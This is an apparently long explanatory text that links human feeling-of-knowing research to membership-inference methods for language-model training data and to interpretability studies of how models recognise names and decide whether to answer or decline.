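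Deceptive questions are also weaker evidence against Hart than they seem, because a student who is sure of knowing the capital of Australia may be detecting a real memory trace of "Sydney". Koriat looked at 19 cases where students chose the wrong alternative and said it was the answer they had been searching for. Their partial clues were 51% accurate when he scored them against that wrong answer, and 31% when he scored them against the right one. The cases are few, but they suggest that the feeling can be tied to something that really is in memory. However, Hart needed the monitor to indicate that the correct answer was in memory, and it cannot do that if it responds equally to "Sydney" and "Canberra".

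On balance, the evidence favors inference. Researchers can strengthen either memory or the feeling of knowing without strengthening the other, which is hard to explain if people are directly checking what is in memory. Inference is also consistent with the high accuracy that first made direct access attractive, because inferences from good clues are usually right.

### When the feeling can be trusted

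People following the crudest version of the accessibility rule would predict success whenever any answer came to mind. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, answers come to mind for 40 and 36 of them are right, so 90% of the predictions of success are correct. On a test that is twice as hard, answers come to mind for 20 questions and 18 are right, which is still 90%. On a deceptive test, answers come to mind for 40 questions but only 10 are right, so 25% of the predictions are correct. The reliability of these predictions depends on the proportion of answers coming to mind that are right, which the person making the predictions cannot know.

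Koriat adds a second condition, that what comes to mind now must resemble what will come to mind later. People can be too confident when a question brings a lot to mind immediately but nothing more afterward, and they can give up on an answer they would have found when the clues come to mind slowly.

Cue familiarity works when people have usually met the subject together with the fact that the question asks for. Most of the time they have, because frequent and recent encounters with a subject make it more familiar and also make facts about it easier to retrieve. Hartin et al., who discuss how children judge whether they know a word, therefore expect the strategy to give correct judgments in most circumstances. Their exception is an object that someone has seen many times without learning its name. Similarly, the Israeli students had probably heard of Yale often, but seldom in a sentence that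 also mentioned Connecticut.

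## What trace a model keeps of text it was trained on

Each batch of training text changes a language model's weights slightly, and the only trace a passage leaves is its share in those changes. The model keeps no list of its training texts, so researchers must infer from its responses whether it was trained on a given passage, which they call membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are nonmembers. A membership signal is any measurable difference between a model's responses to members and to comparable nonmembers.

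### Loss as a familiarity score

The most obvious signal is how well the model predicts the passage. For a passage of N tokens, x₁ to x_N:

Average log-likelihood = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

p is the probability the model gives each token after processing the ones before it. The loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so text the model predicts well has a low loss.

Training lowers the loss on the text it uses because that is what the procedure aims at. In the simplest version, a training step on passage x nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss L(x) fastest, with a step size η. The effects on x, and on some other passage y, are roughly:

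Change in L(x) ≈ −η ‖∇L(x)‖²

Change in L(y) ≈ −η ∇L(x) · ∇L(y)

The gradient ∇L(x) lists how sensitive the loss on passage x is to each weight. A small enough gradient descent step on x never increases the loss on x. It also decreases the loss on another passage when the gradients of the two passages point in similar directions, as they would for two pancake recipes. Training on one recipe therefore makes the other easier to predict, so a model can have a low loss on the second recipe without having seen it.

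In an invented example, a model is trained on the sentence "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn carrying cellos", with each word counted as one token. Before training, the model gives "ferry" a probability of 0.02, "cellos" 0.001 and each of the other eight words 0.5. The average log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is −1.64. Training raises "ferry" to 0.04 and "cellos" to 0.02 but doesn't change the other eight, so the average rises to −1.27. The change is small because the average includes those eight words, which were already easy to predict.

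Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the hard words. Their Min-K% score is the average log-likelihood of the k% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

They chose k = 20, which in the example picks out "ferry" and "cellos". The score rises from −5.41 before training to −3.57 after, an increase about five times as large as the change in the plain average. The hypothesis is that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer.

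On a test built from Wikipedia articles, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. On book excerpts it reached 0.88. Shi and colleagues took the nonmembers in both tests from 2023 and the members in the Wikipedia test from before 2017, a choice of dates that later proved very important.

### Recognition and recall after one to three exposures

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, avoided the problem of dates by controlling what the models saw. He trained each of 19 open models, small by today's standards, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. He then paired each studied sentence with a new one drawn at random from the same posts. If the model had a lower loss on the studied sentence, he counted the trial as correct recognition.

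After one exposure, almost every model scored close to perfect, well above the level Roger Shepard measured in people in a similar 1967 experiment. The comparison with people slightly favors the models, because Shepard's participants had to make the choice themselves, while Orhan inferred each model's choice from two numbers. Accuracy stayed very high when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the old one or differed from it by a single synonym. Those results are harder to interpret, because the test might have favored the blogger's original wording even before the model was trained on it.

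Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave each model the first half of a studied sentence and had it produce the rest. After one exposure the completions were far from perfect, but after three, most models completed ordinary sentences almost word for word.

He then kept training one model on news sentences to see how much it would retain of what it had studied. Recall dropped steeply within about ten updates, while recognition held up much better. The difference was clearest with lists of random words. After those ten updates, the model could no longer complete the lists it had studied, but it still gave them a lower loss than new lists, much as someone who sees their butcher on the bus can find him familiar without recalling who he is.

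One of Orhan's results shows that loss can be misleading evidence of what a model has retained. After seeing lists of random words once, models gave those lists a lower loss than ordinary English sentences, whereas before, the sentences had the lower loss. But the sentences had also become less likely, so the models may have partly learned to expect lists of random words in general, as the second equation above would predict. Only the comparison with other random lists shows that the models retained something about the particular lists they had seen.

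### Recognizing a fact and producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ran a comparison similar to Orhan's, but on facts instead of sentences. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure, sometimes a wrong one, was right.

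Every model learned to verify answers before it learned to generate them. For part of training, the models judged proposed answers well above chance but could produce almost none themselves. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Both results match Orhan's.

The loss was a poor guide to either stage. It fell smoothly while the gap between verification and generation opened and then closed. During the later training on unrelated facts, the loss on the original sentences rose in step with the collapse of generation, even though the models could still verify the facts. This need not conflict with Orhan's use of loss to measure recognition, because he compared the losses of two sentences at the same moment, and both losses can rise while the difference between them remains.

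A gap between verification and generation also appears in large commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score when they proposed it 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average of 84% on verification. Guessing would score 50% on verification and almost 0% on generation. The model therefore got 68% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on verification (0.34 out of 0.50) and about 50% of the way on generation, so adjusting for guessing cuts the gap roughly in half.

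Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found a related gap between encoding a fact and recalling it. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer questions about it without that context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 25 to 33%. When allowed to reason, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

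Their definitions widen this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and 66% as known, even if it had no special difficulty with recall. Results on different questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

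Questions that reverse the order of the source give better evidence. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on such reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they had to pick it from a list. They used the same tests in both directions, so the definitions cannot explain the difference.

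This work supports the comparison with recall and recognition tests, but it is weaker evidence about whether models rely on familiarity or recollection, since either can produce a pass on a recognition test. A model that reasons before judging a proposed cure may produce its own answer and compare the two. The strongest hint of familiarity is a mistake models made after Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained them on the new version. The models gave only the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to verify. People in Yonelinas's exclusion test made the same sort of error with words that were only familiar. A simpler possible explanation for the models' mistake is that the new training sentences did not mark the old answer as wrong.

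Confusing familiarity with truth matters to an overseer whatever the cause, because a model's "yes, that is right" may show only that the claim appeared in its training text.

### Why ordinary text looks familiar

Consider an email beginning "Thank you for your message. I will reply soon." A model may never have seen that exact wording but still predict each word easily. Suppose it gives eight of the first ten tokens a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.2. The Min-20% score for those ten tokens is −1.61, higher than the −3.57 of the ferry sentence, which the model was trained on. Any cutoff that classifies the ferry sentence as training data would therefore misclassify the email. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of Min-K%, which tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

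The usual remedy is to measure a passage's relative familiarity. One method takes the first model's loss and subtracts the loss of a second, smaller model that has memorized little. If the first model has a loss of 1.27 on the ferry sentence and 0.88 on the email, and the second has 1.64 and 0.88, only the ferry sentence counts as familiar. It is hard to find a second model that was not trained on the same text. Another method, called zlib after a file-compression program, divides the loss by the size of the compressed text. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low loss on it counts less as a sign of familiarity.

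Such corrections do not help if the test is unfair because members and nonmembers can be told apart without the model. In the Wikipedia test of Shi and colleagues, the members were articles from before 2017 and the nonmembers described events from 2023 onward. A program could sort many of them by looking for the string "2023". In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that simple programs that never consult the model could reliably separate members from nonmembers in the tests then in use. A high score on such a test might reflect memory of the articles or only a difference between old and new articles. A blind baseline, a classifier that sees only the text, shows how much of the score can be explained without memory.

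Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, built a harder test by pairing the 2016 version of a Wikipedia summary with one from 2024 or later. They kept the two lengths within 20% and required a minimum amount of rewriting. The same models did much worse on this test.

| Model | Loss, original test | Loss, harder test | Min-K%, original test | Min-K%, harder test |
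|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Some of the drop may occur because the new test is too hard rather than because the old one was too easy. A model trained on the 2016 summary will also predict the unchanged sentences in the 2024 version well.

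### What remains when the texts match

The cleanest test so far uses OLMo 2, a model family whose developers have published all its training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took nonmembers from the same sources as the members and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. They then searched for members that matched the nonmembers in length and word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text, so word choice barely distinguished members from nonmembers.

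Zlib, one of the oldest of the 15 methods that needed no labeled examples, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and plain loss 0.65, and the average over all 15 was 0.58. Detectors trained on labeled members and nonmembers did not beat zlib, and the best of them fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on types of text it had not been trained on. Average scores rose with model size from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and then nearly leveled off.

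The averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. Among the methods that worked at all, the average AUROC was 0.86 on sets of math problems that people had compiled for training or testing models, and 0.59 on everything else. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, zlib reached 0.99 on the largest model. Academic papers gave 0.50 and general web pages 0.62. Repetition does not explain the difference, because the web pages appeared in the training data nine times on average and one of the math sets only 1.5 times. Mathematical content does not explain it either, because math problems from an online forum scored 0.61. The study does not establish the cause.

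It also shows that a badly matched test can mask a real signal or produce a false one. When the researchers drew members at random from the same sources, without the matching, every method's scores changed, by up to 0.42 and in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of plain loss rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31.

### Reading the trace from activations

Loss depends only on a model's final output, and its activations might hold more information about its training text. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained a probe at each layer of a model to separate members from nonmembers. On the paired Wikipedia summaries, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2 peaked at an AUROC of 0.78 around layer 20, far above a blind baseline. On two sets of conversations and instructions from the later training of another model,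 Tülu 3, the AUROC was only 0.553 and 0.605 near the last layer.

The probe's score of 0.78 is the best evidence that activations carry a membership signal that is mostly absent from loss, but some of that score may not come from memory. The blind baseline used word counts and simple text statistics. A language model's activations capture much more, possibly including whether a summary is written in the style of 2016 or 2024. Running the same probe on a model trained on neither version would show how much of the score remains without exposure.

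Dai and colleagues then asked where in the model the trace lies. They measured how much each layer reveals about the next token of a text, in two ways:

Decodable information: D = L_null − L_probe

Used information: U = L_null − L_lens

All three terms are average losses on the correct next token. L_null is the loss of a baseline that predicts from token frequencies alone. L_probe is the loss of a probe trained to predict the next token from the layer's activations. L_lens is the loss from feeding those activations directly into the model's own output stage, with no new training. If the three losses are 5.0, 3.0 and 3.5, then D is 2.0 and U is 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is information that a probe can extract but that the model's output stage can't yet decode at that layer. The word "used" slightly overstates what U measures in the middle layers, because the model never sends their activations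 directly to its output.

The researchers compared how much training changed each number for members and for nonmembers, because neither number measures membership by itself. If U rises by 0.3 for members and 0.1 for nonmembers, the membership effect is 0.2.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the members' text raised both D and U more for members than for non-members. A different method rewarded models for reconstructing candidate texts, to bring out any memory of them. It left D about equal for the two groups but preserved U better for members, by 0.18 to 0.20 at the last layer. In that case the model had not stored noticeably more about the members, but its output drew more on what it had already stored. Each run used only 16 or 32 members.

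### Contamination that leaves no trace in the loss

Developers now often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The reward does not depend on how the solution is worded. Dai and colleagues tested whether this training leaves a detectable sign of which problems were used. They mixed 64 problems from a well-known math test with 576 others, trained Qwen2 on the mixture, and held back 64 more from the same test. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on written solutions.

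| Training | AUROC from loss | AUROC from Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56 for the members, the problems used in training, and by the same amount for the nonmembers. But the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the nonmembers. Someone who checked only the loss would have found no sign that the members had been in training, even though training had affected how well the model solved them.

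The size of that effect is very uncertain because each group had only 64 problems. The 95% interval for the final accuracy gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points, and more than half of the gap's widening came from the nonmembers getting worse. The lack of a signal in the loss is a firmer result. Other methods of detecting this kind of training may work better, and some use the model's written reasoning.

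Fine-tuning can be hard to detect as well. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 200 math problems each, for 10 and 20 passes, to make memorization as visible as possible. Loss-based scores distinguished those problems from 200 unseen ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.65. One model's AUROC was already near 0.65 before the extra training, so memorization during that training cannot explain that part of its result. Its seen and unseen problems also came from partly different collections. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, which would have shown how far the AUROC could differ from 0.5 by chance.

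Twenty passes left less of a trace for Li and colleagues than two did for Dai and colleagues, probably because the two studies scored different text. Li and colleagues measured the loss on the answer given the problem, although the models had trained on long worked solutions. Dai and colleagues measured it on the solutions themselves. Loss seems to detect training best when the model was trained directly on the words being scored. A low AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen a problem.

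### Whether the model itself can tell

All these signals require reading the model's probabilities or activations. A simpler method is to show the model a passage among paraphrases of it and ask which is the original. When Hallinan and colleagues tried this on LLaMA and Tülu models, the AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.53. It reached 0.85 with GPT-3.5 and passages from famous books, but the nonmembers were books published after 2023, so the score may partly reflect that difference. The two methods in *OLMo-Detect* that rely on prompting the model averaged 0.49.

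The failure may be partly due to the question format, since weak models do poorly on multiple-choice questions of any kind. Hallinan and colleagues had more success when they gave models the first half of a passage 50 times and measured how much the continuations overlapped with the real second half. On the paired Wikipedia summaries, this method scored 0.55 to 0.64 for the LLaMA models, at least as good as the loss. A model's continuations can therefore show signs that it has seen a text even when its answer to a direct question is close to a guess.

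Dai and colleagues also tried to strengthen the trace by steering. They found a stable direction in the activations that separated members from nonmembers after fine-tuning, and added it while the model ran. Adding it at one layer made no reliable difference, and adding it at four successive layers raised the AUROC of the loss to only 0.60. The direction seems to have some effect on the output, but not enough to make the model recognize members dependably.

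How reliably we can tell that a model has seen a text thus depends mostly on the text and the training. With access to token probabilities, we can tell almost perfectly for sentences the model was just trained on and for some sets of math problems. For an ordinary web page among trillions of training tokens, the best methods are only modestly better than chance, and using activations might or might not improve on that. Asking the model directly currently adds almost nothing. Even certainty that a model has seen a text would establish only exposure, since Orhan's models recognized word lists they could not complete. Exposure to a famous name is probably easier to detect than exposure to a single passage, because the name may appear in thousands of different training texts.

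## How a model recognizes a name and decides to answer

When a user asks where a basketball player was born, a model can recall the birthplace, make one up or say it doesn't know. Researchers have traced part of the process behind each response. It begins when the model processes the player's name.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that distinguish names a model knows about from names it does not. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a film's director or a player's teams. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest.

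"Known" therefore means that the model could supply some facts, not just that it had seen the name. But the label applies to the name as a whole, so a player counts as known if the model gives his birthplace and teams correctly, even if it gets his date of birth wrong. A name can also count as known because of a lucky guess, such as when a song's title hints at its genre.

The researchers then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

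Separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They wanted features that work for names in general, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. Suppose two features had these scores:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

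Feature A is the better detector of known players, but feature B ranks higher. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. Both kinds of feature worked best in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

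In the sentences used to find the features, the name came before the fact that the model had to supply. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the name cannot depend on later words. A feature at "LeBron James" therefore has the same value whether the rest of the sentence is about his team or about something the model has never learned about him.

Models may identify the particular name before they produce this general signal. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons in the early layers of Qwen models that respond to one person or place, including one that responds to the name Paris in several scripts. Suppressing the London neuron in Qwen3-8B impaired the model's output about London more than its output about Paris, though the effect was less clean than in the older Qwen2.5.

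As a check on their features, Ferrando and colleagues tried them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs that activate the feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The pattern is in the right direction, but the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. Some misses may be reasonable, because a new song can share its title with an old one. Even so, an overseer should not assume that the model knows a subject just because the "unknown" signal is absent.

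Known names are also easier to predict, since "James" so often follows "LeBron", and the features might be responding only to that. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token never exceeded 0.067, which the researchers considered negligible. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature that is rarely active cannot correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. For a simple on/off feature that is active on a share p of tokens:

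Correlation = (difference in average probability, in standard deviations) × √(p(1 − p))

The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens, and the square root of that fraction is 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large. The calculation is approximate because the feature also varies in strength, but it suggests that the feature tends to be active on predictable tokens. A feature for famous names would be expected to do the same, so the test cannot establish whether this one detects famous names or predictable tokens. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability explains it less well.

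### From the name to the fact

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads combine the words of a name at its last token. Later heads carry facts from that token to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

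The fetching heads attend more to a name when the model knows it. To test whether the entity features contribute to this difference, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model at the last token of the name. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name, even for people the model knew, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

They compared these changes with the effects of ten random features. The known-entity direction raised average attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and the same was true for seven of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity direction lowered average attention significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity feature had the expected effect in nine comparisons.

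Recognition thus seems to make the model more likely to retrieve facts, much as Koriat and Levy-Sadot found that a familiar subject leads people to search their memory. But extra attention cannot supply a fact the model never stored. When steering makes an invented player look familiar, later attention heads may simply retrieve whatever the model loosely associates with the name.

### Steering a model to decline or invent

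The same directions affect whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions it cannot answer. Without steering, the model declined some and made up answers to others. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline nearly all 100. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

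To remove the direction instead, they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along it:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

Here W is a weight matrix whose rows write into the activations, and d is the unknown-entity direction, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of each row that points along d. Refusals fell sharply, so the direction contributes to the model's ordinary refusals as well as those that steering produces.

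The known-entity direction had less effect. It could make Gemma invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise decline to discuss, but overall it reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, before fine-tuning for chat. This suggests that fine-tuning linked refusals to an existing signal for unknown names instead of creating a new one. The signal has less influence on how a model answers questions about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a player or song, its answers leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted them only modestly.

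The steering was also strong, at about twice the size of the activations it changed. In one example, Gemma was asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, it answered Berlin. With the unknown-entity direction at a strength of 200, it replied that it lacked access to such information. At 500 it began describing a soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced near-nonsense. Random features at the same strength did not have the same effect on refusals, which is the best reason to think that the direction matters and not just the steering strength.

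### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features replace part of Haiku, and used it to graph how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model answers a given prompt. Each graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by changing the features in Haiku itself.

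Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When it completed a sentence about him outside the chat format, it said he played pickleball. In the chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The graph contained features that pushed toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant strengthen the "can't answer" features, so refusing appears to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further. These unfamiliar-name features also seem to become active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

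When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features associated with Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features. This prevents a refusal, so Haiku answers "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question. Haiku stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The change removed the refusal without giving the model any information about Batkin. When the researchers suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

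Not every test fitted this account, since activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. In Gemma the asymmetry was reversed. The unknown-entity direction reliably produced refusals, and the known-entity direction had little effect. Differences in the models, the features or the steering strengths could explain this.

Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects, and they conclude they have identified only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The study shows that a default refusal operates in these cases, but not how often it determines whether Haiku answers.

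### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The clearest natural failure came when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

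In the Batson case, none of the known-answer features were active, and the "can't answer" features produced a refusal. Activating the known-answer features made Haiku invent a paper, and stronger activation increased the effect.

In the Karpathy case, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active without any intervention, though more weakly. These features suppressed the ones for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer. Haiku then produced a plausible title from its associations, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is among the best known in that field. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer.

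To answer correctly, the model needed a link between Karpathy and a particular title. Its recognition of Karpathy apparently suppressed the refusal. Recognition would have been an adequate guide if the question had been about his field, because a model that recognizes him can very probably name it. But it was not an adequate guide to whether the model could name one of his papers, and nothing later in the process corrected the mistake.

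The label "known answer" is therefore too strong, at least here, because the features were active when the model gave a wrong answer. They were less active than for Jordan, which could mean that they carry some information about the answer as well as the subject, but one comparison cannot establish that. The example also doesn't rule out that Haiku had learned a correct title and failed to retrieve it, as Calderon and colleagues found that models had encoded some facts they could not recall.

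More training in declining questions may not easily fix such errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on what the model has learned about the subject, as in the Karpathy example, from wrong answers with no such basis. The researchers fine-tuned models to decline 1,000 questions that had led to baseless answers and to keep giving the same correct answers to 1,000 others. The models then declined only 28% of the questions that had led to the first kind of error. Training directly on that kind raised the figure only to 33%. The researchers think the internal states behind these errors differ too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

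### Whether other models work the same way

Not all models decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying fame. Some models often declined questions about obscure people, while others always produced a confident biography.

Kazei (2026) argues in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that the small model Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default from Haiku. Of 784 factual questions, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions named a year, so a recent date seems to prompt the refusals. On obscure questions about earlier events, it was wrong two thirds of the time and never declined.

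Kazei also looked for features that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Refusals had clear features of their own, including one for the word "As", which begins the model's usual remark about its knowledge cutoff. Wrong answers had no comparable features, as one would expect if the model attempts an answer by default. But the autoencoder reconstructed only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed such features. The experiment also did not look for known-entity features, so Qwen might recognize names without using that recognition to decide when to decline.

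Steering showed that the refusal direction has little to do with knowledge. Kazei added the direction once, just before the model began its answer, for 30 questions from each group. Steering strengths are relative to the size of the activations.

| Original response | Pushed away from refusal (1.2×) | Pushed toward refusal (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% declined | 30% declined, though 97% opened with refusal wording |
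| Refusal | 77% became wrong answers, 17% still declined | 100% declined |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 57% still correct |

Removing the refusals produced mostly wrong answers, so the refusals had not been blocking facts the model could recall. When the push to its activations made the model begin with refusal wording, it usually answered anyway. Forcing it to start with those words without changing any activations produced about the same share of complete refusals. In Kazei's account, the direction controls how the response opens, and much of what follows depends on whether the model has the fact.

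Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku. It declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. That fits the results, but refusal rates on questions about recent events cannot show whether Llama has a circuit like Haiku's for unfamiliar names.

A broader study compared ten open models from five families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, scored each model's preference just before it began to respond:

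Margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins a refusal

If "The" scores 12 and "Unfortunately" scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions, the margin was usually lower than on answerable ones, but it was still positive 27% of the time on average.

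The researchers then identified the components that affected the margin most, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote refusal came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated mistaken refusals. The model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the output of the refusal-promoting components was multiplied by a thousand.

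This looks like the reverse of Haiku's default refusal, but the two studies used different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information. Such a passage can be full of familiar names, so a model would have to detect the missing information in order to refuse. The two studies may describe different parts of the decision. The 2026 experiments also used fairly small open models, so they don't show how the largest commercial models of 2026 decide whether to answer.

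### Detecting invented names in long answers

In a long answer, the model introduces most of the names itself. Some of the researchers who found the entity features later built probes to flag invented people, dates and citations as the model writes them. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in a set of answers and label it as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and each name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token. This matters for phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

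On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly, reached 0.71. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the better probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. In an answer with 40 supported items and 10 unsupported ones, it would flag about 4 supported items and 7 unsupported ones.

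Labeling errors limit how precisely these figures can be interpreted. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

The probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so they must respond largely to something a model can detect by reading a name rather than to a trace left by inventing it. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Both results make sense if a probe depends partly on whether the model reading the text knows the name, although the probes on larger models may also have done better because they had more adjustable weights.

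On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers, meaning those in which a probe scored any token too high, improved accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

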